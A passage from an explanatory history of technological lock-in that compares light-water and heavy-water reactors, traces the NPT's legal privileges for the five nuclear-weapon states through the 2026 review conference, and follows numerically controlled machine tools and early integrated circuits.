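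The clearest example is in Canada, where Ontario Hydro, the provincial electricity company, opened four heavy-water units at Pickering, near Toronto, in the early 1970s. Starting up the first unit took 91 days, the second 53, the third 18 and the fourth 12. Conditions for learning were about as favourable as possible, because the same company was starting nearly identical machines one after another on one site.

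Pickering also shows that Canadian engineers learned quickly from a few heavy-water units, so rapid learning was not unique to light-water reactors. If American companies had ordered as many heavy-water reactors as light-water ones, the heavy-water designs would presumably have improved too, which is the core of Cowan's argument.

American construction costs are harder to reconcile with it. Gillespie and colleagues describe a "reverse learning curve", in which reactors took longer and cost more to build over time. Plants finished after 1975 took on average more than twice as long to build as those finished before, and plants finished after 1985 cost more than three times as much as earlier ones. Safety rules tightened, especially after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and designs grew larger and more complex before engineers had mastered the smaller ones. Zimmerman's estimates are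 compatible with this, because experience may have held costs down while other causes pushed them up by more.

Ownership probably mattered as well. About half of the American power companies that bought reactors bought only one, so they could not apply what they learned to a second. Ontario Hydro had four units in a row. Experience at one company does not automatically help the next, because much of the skill is tacit.

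Learning from experience seems to explain why light water stayed ahead after the 1970s better than it explains why it won in the 1960s. American companies ordered most of their reactors before large plants had been running long enough for anyone to learn much from them. At that point the companies had only the navy's record with small reactors, the manufacturers' prices and the expectation that costs would fall.

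### Was light water inferior?

Cowan's best evidence that light-water reactors were inferior to heavy-water reactors is their lower load factor. A reactor's load factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it would produce running at full power all the time. Up to 1987, light-water reactors averaged 63 per cent and heavy-water reactors 73 per cent. At those rates, a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor would produce about 5.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and a heavy-water reactor of the same size about 6.4 billion. Since most of the cost of nuclear power is in building the plant, a sixth more electricity from the same capacity is worth a great deal.

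Part of the difference comes from design, because operators can refuel a Candu while it is running but have to shut down a light-water reactor. But most heavy-water reactors were in Canada under a few experienced operators, while light-water reactors were spread across many countries and companies, some of which ran them badly. Cowan acknowledges that his figures do not account for differences in regulation. When he averages by country, the light-water figure is much higher, mainly because Belgium and Sweden ran their reactors extremely well, but it is still below the heavy-water figure.

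He also cites a cost comparison that favoured Pickering over Zion, a light-water station in Illinois. The size of the advantage depended on an assumption about how well a light-water station would have run. One estimate used the world average load factor and the other a higher one, on the grounds that Ontario Hydro would have managed the plant better than most. The figures came from Ontario Hydro and a paper given at a symposium on the Candu, neither a neutral source. Comparing two stations also cannot separate the effect of the reactor design on cost from the effects of local wages, interest rates and management.

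Later figures weaken the case. The IAEA's *Cumulative Performance Factors for Non-Prototype Reactors up to 2003* gives large heavy-water reactors a performance factor of 80.0 per cent, large pressurised water reactors 75.5 and large boiling water reactors 72.2. Among reactors below 600 megawatts, however, pressurised water reactors did better than heavy-water reactors, at 78.5 per cent against 66.0. The AGRs scored 68.2 per cent, so their good years in the 1980s had not made up for the rest. The table leaves out reactors that had closed by then, so it overstates the performance of any type whose worst reactors shut early.

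The IAEA reports that light water reactors had the highest median load factors of any type in the decade to 2024, at 90.4 per cent for boiling water reactors and 83.7 per cent for pressurised water reactors. These medians are not directly comparable with Cowan's averages, but heavy water has clearly lost its ten-point lead.

That does not prove that light water was always the better design, because its operators had several more decades and many more reactors to learn from, and many of the remaining Candus are old. *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, finds that average performance rose in every decade from the 1970s, with the largest gains in the 1980s and 1990s. Cowan's data stop in 1987, partway through that improvement. If experience improves whichever design people adopt, his theory would predict the later figures even if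 the inferior design had won.

Gillespie and colleagues challenge this more directly, arguing that heavy-water, fast breeder, sodium-graphite and organic-moderated reactors failed in the United States mainly because light-water reactors were cheaper and more reliable in the Atomic Energy Commission's own experiments and demonstration plants. After the alternatives did poorly in a second round of demonstrations, the Commission concentrated on improving light water. On this view the government picked a winner after a trial, but the trial was uneven. Light-water manufacturers already had money and experience from the navy, while some of the alternatives were being tried at power-station scale for the first time. The trial is good evidence that light water was the most practical choice for an American company in the early 1960s, but much weaker evidence about what the other designs could have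 become.

Safety may be another disadvantage. The compact core that suited a submarine produces a lot of heat in a small space, so it can overheat quickly if cooling fails. A large mass of graphite heats up much more slowly, which advocates of gas-cooled reactors emphasized in the 1980s. But the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was moderated by graphite and cooled by water, so the moderator alone does not determine how safe a reactor is.

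Cowan concedes that nobody can prove light water inferior. He defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had survived, and only one did, so the comparison can't be made directly. His evidence makes it plausible that heavy water would have done at least as well, but it does not show that the world lost much by not choosing it.

### What the Soviet Union chose

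The Soviet Union is the best available test of whether the outcome depended on the American lead, because American firms sold no reactors there. Soviet engineers developed two main types. The graphite-moderated, water-cooled type was used at Chernobyl, and the VVER, a pressurised water reactor, first supplied power in 1964. The VVER did better, and the Soviet Union exported it to its allies. In 2003 the IAEA's table listed 50 working VVERs and 13 large graphite reactors. The Chernobyl accident had discouraged further building of the graphite type.

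So a country outside the American market also came to rely mainly on pressurised water, which makes it less likely that light water succeeded only because of Westinghouse and General Electric. Without the American push, light water might well still have been one of the leading designs, although France and perhaps Britain could have kept gas-graphite for longer.

The test is imperfect because Soviet engineers could read American publications, and the Soviet navy also put pressurised water reactors in its submarines. Which country led may have mattered less than the fact that a navy was among the first large customers in both. If electricity companies had paid for the early reactors, the technology might have developed differently whichever country came first.

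### Reactors in 2025 and 2026

The share of light-water reactors has not begun to shrink. The table combines the IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors*, whose total matches the agency's count for the end of 2024, with its *Under Construction Reactors* (2025), from December 2025.

| Type | In operation | Under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water (light water) | 307 | 55 |
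| Boiling water (light water) | 43 | 2 |
| Heavy water | 46 | 1 |
| Water-cooled, graphite-moderated | 10 | 0 |
| Gas-cooled, graphite-moderated | 8 | 0 |
| Fast | 2 | 4 |
| High-temperature gas-cooled | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 417 | 62 |

Light-water reactors made up 84 per cent of reactors in operation, about 90 per cent of the capacity, and 92 per cent of reactors under construction. Of the two types, pressurised water reactors are still increasing in number, while boiling water reactors have become fewer in recent years.

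The navy's choice fixed the basic reactor design, but the American manufacturers that first sold it have not kept their position in the market. The World Nuclear Association reports that construction started on eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia. China mostly builds its own pressurised water models, one family of which derives from a Westinghouse design.

The older rivals are mostly in decline. Britain's eight AGRs will have to close by the end of this decade because their graphite is ageing, according to *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), an overview by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS. Britain is building two large pressurised water reactors at Hinkley Point. Canada retired Pickering's units 1 and 4 in 2024, after more than fifty years, and its 17 remaining Candus are 41 years old on average. Heavy-water reactors have better prospects in India, which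 connected one of a Candu-derived design to the grid in 2024 and another in 2025, and in Romania, which plans to complete two more Candus by 2031.

Among newer designs, fast reactors have made the most progress. Russia is building the lead-cooled BREST-300. India has been building a prototype fast breeder for more than ten years, which shows how slow a first plant can be. China already runs a small high-temperature gas-cooled station, and the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* lists a November 2026 construction start for a 600-megawatt successor at Xuwei. These gas-cooled reactors can supply much hotter steam than light-water reactors, so their operators can sell heat to chemical plants as well as electricity. Selling heat may be an easier way into the market than competing with light-water reactors on electricity alone.

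Many developers hope that small reactors, which factories could produce in series, will give designs other than light water a fresh start. So far light water has done well among small reactors too. In April 2025 the Canadian regulator licensed construction of the country's first commercial small reactor, a boiling water reactor at Darlington in Ontario, designed by General Electric and Hitachi and called the BWRX-300. The regulator had overseen heavy-water stations for half a century, so its decision shows that rules written around one type of reactor need not exclude every other. But the BWRX-300 could draw on sixty years of commercial experience with boiling water reactors, and developers of molten-salt or lead-cooled reactors have no comparable record to offer.

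## The legal status of the first nuclear-armed states, 1945 to the present

Only five countries can belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They qualify because they tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, a condition no other country can now meet. The five states don't have to compete to keep this legal status, unlike the makers of light-water reactors, who have had to keep winning orders for sixty years. The status has long outlasted the technical lead that produced it.

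### Four years of monopoly

| State | First test | Years after the first American test | Joined the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 0 | 1970 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 | 1970 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 | 1968 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 | 1992 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 | 1992 |

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that some American policymakers expected their nuclear monopoly to last indefinitely, or at least for the foreseeable future. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

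Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so without it the American monopoly might have lasted until about 1951.

Some countries that developed nuclear weapons later also progressed to hydrogen bombs faster. The United States took more than seven years to get from its first nuclear test to its first hydrogen bomb test, while China took 32 months.

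The American nuclear monopoly brought less influence than one might expect. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite having none.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed a way for the United States to give up its monopoly without another country building a bomb. The committee thought inspection alone would fail, because the same plants can supply both power stations and bombs. It wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the enrichment plants. If a government opened a plant of its own, other countries would have a clear warning.

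Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His version added punishment for countries that broke the rules, and barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system of control was working.

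Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would settle the details of control afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what Soviet engineers were building. Even if everyone had complied with Baruch's terms, American engineers would still have known how to make a bomb, and Soviet engineers would not have.

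A United Nations commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and by 1948 the talks were deadlocked. A more generous offer might have failed too, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945 and had little reason to accept permanent second place.

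### The secrecy law of 1946

While Baruch negotiated, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act to protect the American lead, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. Under the act, information about making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them or using that material for power was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The act also barred exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed.

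The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 hindered Britain, an ally, more than the Soviet Union, the main rival, which already had information from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Cut off from American research, Britain turned to natural-uranium reactors and decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Congress reopened extensive weapons cooperation with Britain in 1958, after the British had tested a hydrogen bomb on their own.

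### How the treaty works

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had failed to agree on common rules in 1946, then drafted a treaty together. The Soviet position had changed because the Soviet Union now had a large arsenal and would be among the countries allowed to keep one. Most of the countries that would have to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons were still far from having a bomb.

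The text, available in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office, divides its members into two classes.

| Subject | Nuclear-weapon states | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | Must not transfer them or help others make them | Must not make or acquire them |
| Inspection (Article III) | No duty to accept it | Must accept it for all nuclear material in peaceful use |
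| Civilian nuclear technology (Article IV) | Right to develop it and duty to help share it | Same right and duty |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | Must negotiate in good faith | Same duty |
| Changing the treaty (Article VIII) | Each can block any amendment | Can block one alone only while on the IAEA's governing board |
| Leaving (Article X) | Three months' notice | Same |

Under the bargain, most members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection. In return they get access to civilian technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. They also gain some assurance that their neighbours have given up the bomb too, which grows as more of them join.

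The five nuclear-weapon states get their privileged status from Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the category to countries that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, exactly eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. If the drafters had used a test of technical ability instead of a date, more countries would have qualified as they caught up. No article declares that the five may keep their weapons for ever.

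The cutoff date benefited even countries that initially rejected the treaty. France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968, according to an IAEA voting list, and the communist government in Beijing had no seat at the United Nations at the time. Both stayed out of the treaty until 1992 but still joined as nuclear-weapon states, because that status depended on when a country had tested, regardless of when it signed.

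The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect on 5 March 1970. Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from an Indian defence institute, lists the aims that accompanied this decision, including a ban on nuclear tests, a treaty on the material for bombs and a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. None of the three is in force today. By agreeing to the indefinite extension, the members without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to demand progress on disarmament at each renewal.

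### Would another order of arrival have mattered?

In this case the outcome depended on timing almost by definition, and India may have come close to qualifying. Homi Bhabha, who led its nuclear programme, claimed in October 1964 that India could explode a device within 18 months of deciding to. If he was right, a prompt decision would have produced a test in the spring of 1966, and India might now be a sixth nuclear-weapon state. But he may have been too optimistic, and the drafters might have responded to an Indian test by choosing a different rule. India did not test a device until 1974, more than seven years after the cutoff.

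After 1968, leaving the treaty or staying out of it seems to have become unattractive for most countries. In the General Assembly, four countries had voted against the treaty and 21, including Argentina and Brazil, had abstained. All 25 except India have since joined. Countries outside the treaty came to have difficulty buying civilian nuclear technology and to face suspicion from their neighbours. The arrangement therefore has some features of lock-in, though members can still leave if they think the bomb is worth these consequences.

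### Permanent seats on the Security Council

The five nuclear-weapon states are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The seats went to the leading Allied powers of the Second World War, and not, as many people assume, to states that had the bomb. The UN Charter, which names the permanent members, dates from 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, and France held its seat for more than fourteen years before it tested a bomb.

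The Republic of China, whose government moved to Taiwan in 1949, held China's permanent seat on the UN Security Council until 1971, when the People's Republic took it over. The People's Republic had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, but when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the seat still belonged to a government that had joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state.

The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-armed are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and this overlap now helps them. A country leaving the treaty must notify the Council, where any of the five can veto action against an ally.

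### The four armed states without the status

The treaty did not stop four more countries from building nuclear weapons, which they still have. India described its 1974 test as a peaceful explosion, then openly tested weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed later that month. Israel has never confirmed that it has any. None of these three joined the treaty, so they did not violate it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* points out that other members do not accept that it left legally.

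These countries cannot gain legal status as nuclear-weapon states by having nuclear weapons. Members of the treaty want outsiders to join "without preconditions, as non-nuclear-weapon States", in the words of a United Nations document from the review process. India would have to dismantle its bombs first, as South Africa did before joining in 1991.

The distinction between the nuclear-armed states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the others has become less clear in practice. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their rule against supplying countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. This let India keep its weapons while gaining much of the civilian nuclear trade open to treaty members.

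### The complaint over disarmament

Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figure cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Much of that reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

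Wan (2026) reports in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that all the nuclear-weapon states are modernising their arsenals and some are enlarging them. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues that this weakens the Non-Proliferation Treaty's legitimacy but not its legal force, because demands for restraint now fall mostly on states without nuclear weapons.

Impatience with the five led to a rival treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN adopted in July 2017 and which took effect in January 2021. It bans the weapons for every member and has no cut-off date. The treaty had 75 members and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not taken any weapons out of service.

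Whether the 1968 treaty prevented a better arrangement depends on the alternative. An equal ban would have been fairer, but the five recognized nuclear-armed states would probably not have signed one. Another possibility was that many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, as Kennedy feared. Vermeer counts ten countries that have ever acquired them, although dozens had the ability to. The treaty is only partly responsible for this, because American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to arm.

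### The review of 2026

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 produced no agreed outcome, and neither did those of 2015 and 2022. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three consecutive conferences had never failed before.

The immediate obstacle was a sentence in the draft stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on naming Iran (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the members.

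Iran was probably not the only obstacle to consensus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that another dispute might have prevented consensus instead, and gives much of the blame to the five nuclear-weapon states. These states disagree about almost everything else, but Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators deleted or weakened passages including the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons. The other members managed to keep a call for the five to ratify the test ban.

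The passage on North Korea was also dropped from the draft. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea tried to keep a demand that the country disarm, but Russia objected that the issue was "closed" (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). If others come to share that view, North Korea will have gained through persistence some acceptance that it could not get through the treaty.

The failed conference did not change the legal status of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, because that status does not need renewal. It is therefore very durable in law, but its practical value depends on other countries continuing to do without the bomb. Wan points out that no country has left the treaty since North Korea, yet he sees a risk that the treaty "simply fades into irrelevance".

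Iran could be the next state to leave the NPT. Its members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). An Iranian exit could lead Iran's neighbours to reconsider their own membership, though it would not change the definition in Article IX.

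## Machine tools and integrated circuits, 1946 to the 1980s

In the 1950s and 1960s the US military was the first large buyer of two technologies that later spread through civilian industry. One was the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal by following coded instructions. The other was the integrated circuit, or chip, which combines many electronic components in one piece of semiconductor. Unlike the first nuclear-armed states, the makers of these technologies had no treaty protecting their position, so both technologies eventually had to win customers who were spending their own money. Both did, but the American firms that first made the machine tools had lost much of their market by the 1980s.

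### Recording a machinist or computing the cut

Machine tools are powered machines, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut or shape metal. By the 1940s, factories could make thousands of identical parts on special-purpose machines that needed little skill to run. But most metalworking orders were for small batches, and retooling a special machine for each batch cost too much, so skilled machinists made these batches on general-purpose machines, judging each cut by eye, ear and touch. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history first published in 1984, describes two ways engineers tried to automate this work.

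In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand, or guided a stylus along a template, while the machine recorded its own motions on tape. Playing the tape back made the machine repeat those motions and produce a copy. The machinist never had to explain what he was doing, so the tape captured tacit skill. Two independent inventors worked on this method late in the war, and General Electric took it up soon afterwards.

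With numerical control, nobody had to make a first part. A programmer in an office worked out the cutter's path from the drawing and recorded it on tape as numbers. The calculation was laborious because the centre of the cutter has to stay one cutter radius away from the finished surface, and because the machine approximated curves with short straight cuts. A circle of one-inch radius, accurate to a thousandth of an inch, takes about 70 such cuts. The control unit turned each cut into electrical pulses, each of which moved the machine by half a thousandth of an inch. Sensors reported the actual position so that the unit could correct errors.

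Several people had the second idea independently. The New York inventor Emmanuel Scheyer applied for a patent on a tape-controlled cutting machine in 1912, and the mathematician George Stibbitz designed a milling machine with numerical instructions at Bell Laboratories during the Second World War. Some form of numerical control would therefore probably have appeared no matter who received the Air Force's money.

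### Parsons's contract and MIT's machine

John Parsons ran a Michigan company that made helicopter rotor blades. His workers checked each blade against metal templates, which they shaped by drawing a curve through 17 calculated points and filing by hand. Parsons and his engineer Frank Stulen used IBM calculating equipment to work out 200 points instead. A machinist then drilled a hole at each point and filed off the small ridges between them. The usual tolerance on a template fell from nine thousandths of an inch to one thousandth.

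Parsons next proposed using punched cards to position the machine directly. The Air Force was interested because its new jets needed wing panels with the stiffening ribs cut from the same piece of metal. On 15 June 1949 it gave him a $200,000 contract to build an automatic milling machine in 21 months.

Parsons hired the Servomechanisms Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to design the controls. He wanted a machine that made a series of separate cuts, which workers would then smooth by hand. The MIT engineers wanted continuous control of motion in three directions at once, which required far more computing but could produce almost any shape they could describe mathematically. The laboratory was also developing Whirlwind, an early digital computer, and the harder problem suited its research. By 1951 MIT had its own contract with the Air Force, and Parsons had lost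 control of the project.

MIT demonstrated the machine in September 1952 to 215 people from 130 companies. Albert Thomas, an inventor with a rival system, wrote to *Business Week* to ask why MIT's machine needed 250 electronic tubes and 175 relays when his own used nine tubes and, he claimed, was just as accurate.

Cost was a more serious problem than complexity. Two MIT economists compared the laboratory's costs for sample parts with estimates from ordinary workshops in New England. A senior member of the laboratory noticed that numerical control cost more for the vast majority of the parts, largely because of programming. The published report still called the method competitive, though it warned that the sample was small and uncertain.

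Private firms hesitated, so the Air Force created a market. In 1954 it offered to pay for projects that put numerical control into aircraft factories, and over the next few years it bought more than a hundred numerically controlled machines for its contractors' plants. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* puts military spending on development alone at $62 million.

The Air Force also paid for a programming language, APT, short for Automatically Programmed Tools. A programmer described the part and the cutter's movements in statements resembling English, and a computer calculated the path. Nineteen aircraft companies joined the work in 1957, under MIT's coordination. The Air Force wanted compatible programs partly so that it could send them quickly from one factory to another in an emergency. This made APT general and powerful, but it required the largest computers then available and,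 at first, professional mathematicians, and few small workshops had either.

### Did managers choose numerical control to weaken machinists?

Noble argues that record-playback lost because it left too much power with the machinist, whose skill the tape reproduced. Numerical control moved the decisions to an office, where managers could supervise them. In his account, this suited managers who wanted control over production, engineers who liked mathematical solutions, and an Air Force that wanted uniform parts from many factories.

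His best evidence concerns a third system, the Specialmatic, which F. P. Caruthers designed in the late 1950s. The operator chose the sequence of cuts by inserting steel keys into a drum and set the speeds with dials, so an ordinary machinist could program the machine on the shop floor. An engineer at Gisholt, a machine-tool company, listed this as a fault, writing that the system "does not contribute to close production control by management". Gisholt bought some of the controls but dropped them after Giddings and Lewis took it over. The Air Force was subsidising Giddings and Lewis's own work on numerical control.

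Managers' wish for control evidently affected some purchases, but the experience of the Arma Corporation of Brooklyn suggests that it was not enough to create a market. In 1950 Arma demonstrated a simple numerically controlled lathe that reportedly made in four minutes a part that took a skilled machinist thirty. An unskilled operator could run it, and might have run several at once, so it should have appealed to managers who mainly wanted to do without machinists. Arma received hundreds of inquiries but no orders, then abandoned the lathe as military work for the Korean War increased. The Air Force's money seems to have mattered more than the managers' motives, although Arma gave up too soon for this to be a full test.

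Noble also questions whether the Air Force needed such complicated parts. According to figures he takes from the aeronautical engineer Leon Trilling, the Soviet MiG-15 fighter had a thrust-to-weight ratio of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the American F-80. Soviet designers relied on larger engines and simpler, less heavily equipped aircraft. The American requirement was therefore a choice about how to build fighters. Once the Air Force had made that choice, its contractors still had to find a way to cut the parts.

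### The technical case for aircraft parts

Record-playback can repeat only a movement that somebody has already made. To cut a surface that curves in several directions, the machine has to move along three axes at once at changing speeds, and the Air Force soon wanted five axes. No machinist can do that accurately by turning handles. He could trace a model of the part, but somebody would first have to make the model accurately, which was the problem that had led Parsons to use numbers.

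*Nationale Entwicklungspfade der Fertigungstechnik* (Hirsch-Kreinsen 2004), a German study of how manufacturing technology developed in different countries, accepts that these shapes required the elaborate controls MIT had built. It adds that American aircraft companies had expanded enormously during the war with workers who had learned only a narrow task. These workers could hardly have made the new parts on conventional machines. Office programming therefore made up for a shortage of skill as well as taking decisions away from skilled workers.

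Conventional machine tools could achieve high precision without numerical control. Modern Machine Shop's *MMS Looks Back* recounts a 1964 report in an American trade magazine on the flight-control components of the XB-70A, a prototype supersonic bomber. Some of these parts had to be accurate to a ten-thousandth of an inch, yet most of the work was done on fairly conventional machines, with careful setup and measurement. Numerical control was most clearly better for making complicated shapes.

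The technical case is therefore strong for the parts the Air Force was paying for and much weaker for the shafts, brackets and housings that most workshops made. Record-playback or the Specialmatic might have worked well for those, but neither had a sponsor that would pay for years of improvement. Recording did succeed in paint spraying, where by the end of the 1960s manufacturers were selling robots that workers taught by guiding the arm through the job once.

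### The German path

West German engineers began developing numerical control in earnest in the early 1960s, about a decade after MIT's demonstration. They drew on American experience, but most of their machines were simpler. American controls typically steered the cutter along a curve in several dimensions, while German ones usually moved the tool to a set position or cut in a straight line. This was enough for much ordinary work and far easier to program. Many German machines also let the operator enter or change part of the program at the machine.

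Hirsch-Kreinsen, who drew on more than 30 interviews with early specialists in the two countries, traces the difference to who designed the machines and who bought them. In the United States the main designers were computer specialists and electrical engineers working on military contracts. Parsons himself called the Air Force programmes "a monstrous technological boondoggle". In Germany, machine-tool makers of many sizes worked with university engineering institutes that took much of their research from industry. The makers sold mostly to engineering firms that made small batches to order and employed workers with a full apprenticeship. These firms needed machines they could adjust quickly, and their shop-floor workers were able to adjust them.

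The comparison weakens Noble's explanation without refuting it. German managers also admired the idea of separating planning from manual work, but their factories could not run that way, so the desire for control cannot by itself explain the American design. Germany's aircraft and arms manufacturers, which made the same kinds of parts as American ones, also preferred the American technology and used systems that were imported from the United States or followed American models.

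Law could also influence how firms used the machines. In Norway, where employers had to consult unions about new technology, the operators of numerically controlled machines also learned to program them, according to Noble.

The American lead did not fix one design for everyone. Unlike railways, which had to match their neighbours' track, buyers of machine tools did not need the same machines as their neighbours. A German workshop could choose a German control system and lose little, as long as the finished parts matched the customer's drawing.

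### How American makers lost the market

Numerical control became cheaper during the 1960s, and in the early 1970s controls began to use small computers, and later microprocessors. The new controls could store a program, so an operator could correct it at the machine instead of sending a punched tape back to the office. They also removed much of the advantage of expensive special-purpose electronics, in which American companies had the most experience.

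German firms were well placed for this change, because they had for years been making controls that operators could program. Hirsch-Kreinsen dates their great export success from the mid-1970s. Japanese firms did even better by selling small workshops standard, reliable and fairly cheap machines, most of which used controls from a single specialist company, Fanuc. In 1982 Japan overtook the United States and West Germany to become the world's largest producer of machine tools. In 1986 the American government, citing national security, persuaded Japan and Taiwan to limit their machine tool exports to the United States.

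The National Academies' *The Department of Defense, Prime Contractors, and the Machine Tool Industry*, a committee report from the early 1980s, concluded that the military was only partly responsible for the industry's condition. In 1978 the Defense Department itself placed only about 4 per cent of domestic machine-tool orders, while the car industry placed nearly 30 per cent. On a broad estimate that included suppliers at every level, military demand was still no more than a fifth of the total. These figures are a reason for caution about blaming the Air Force for training American manufacturers to make machines that few others wanted.

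Other causes had little to do with defence. American manufacturers had a large home market and felt less need to export, and investors' demand for quarterly profits discouraged spending that would take years to pay off.

But sales in 1978 are a poor measure of the military's influence on designs from the 1950s, when it paid for most of the machines. The military's later programmes did little to correct the problem. The National Academies committee found that the services gave most of their outside funding for new manufacturing methods to weapons contractors and independent laboratories, and very little directly to machine-tool companies. The contractor that developed a method was often the only one to use it.

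The technology survived the decline of the firms that first sold it. Machine tools around the world still run on numerical instructions, and many use versions of G-code, which the American electronics industry standardised in the 1960s. Japanese and German manufacturers could adopt the code without losing sales to American firms.

### The military's own plans for smaller electronics

By the late 1950s, missiles and aircraft carried thousands of transistors and other components, which workers had to connect by hand. Every joint added weight and could fail. The Army, Navy and Air Force all paid for research into better methods, and each favored a different approach.

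The Army supported micro-modules, with the electronics company RCA as its main contractor. Manufacturers put each component on a small, standard-sized ceramic wafer, stacked the wafers and joined them with wires along the edges. The stacks took up less room than ordinary circuits and suited automatic assembly. But the components were still separate, so the design reduced wiring without eliminating it.

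The Air Force backed a more radical idea, molecular electronics, and in 1959 gave Westinghouse a contract to pursue it. Its supporters hoped to grow a crystal that would do the work of a whole circuit, such as an amplifier, without containing identifiable transistors or resistors. This might eventually have made components unnecessary, but nobody knew how to design such a crystal for most purposes. The Navy meanwhile put much of its effort into thin films laid on glass or ceramic.

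Two companies working with their own money found the successful answer. In September 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a circuit with all its components in one piece of germanium, a semiconductor. He had recently joined the company, which was working on micro-modules, and he thought them a poor solution. A few months later Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to connect components on a silicon chip with metal printed over an insulating layer. He used the planar process, which his colleague Jean Hoerni had just developed for making transistors on a flat, protected silicon surface. Noyce's version became the basis of commercial production.

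Silicon circuits kept the familiar components, so engineers could design them with the methods they already had. Printing replaced most of the hand wiring, and a factory could make many circuits at once on one wafer. Micro-modules also kept the familiar components, and molecular electronics promised similar gains in manufacturing, but neither offered both advantages. Two companies reached similar results within months of each other, so the invention probably did not depend on either one.

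Some of the military's research money was useful. The Air Force first funded a different idea, but after Kilby's demonstration it supported further work at Texas Instruments, which in 1961 delivered a small computer made from 587 chips. That contract helped prove a device that had been invented privately.

### Minuteman II and Apollo

Two government projects then bought chips in quantity. The Air Force chose them for the guidance computer of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile, because the computer had to be light and work without repair in an underground silo. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory chose them in 1962 for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon.

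The first version of the Apollo computer contained about 4,100 chips of a single type, a logic gate that gave a positive signal only when all three of its inputs were off. Engineers can build any digital logic from enough of these gates, so the laboratory accepted a less efficient design to have only one product to test. Its suppliers got long production runs of a single chip, and the testers learned quickly why chips failed.

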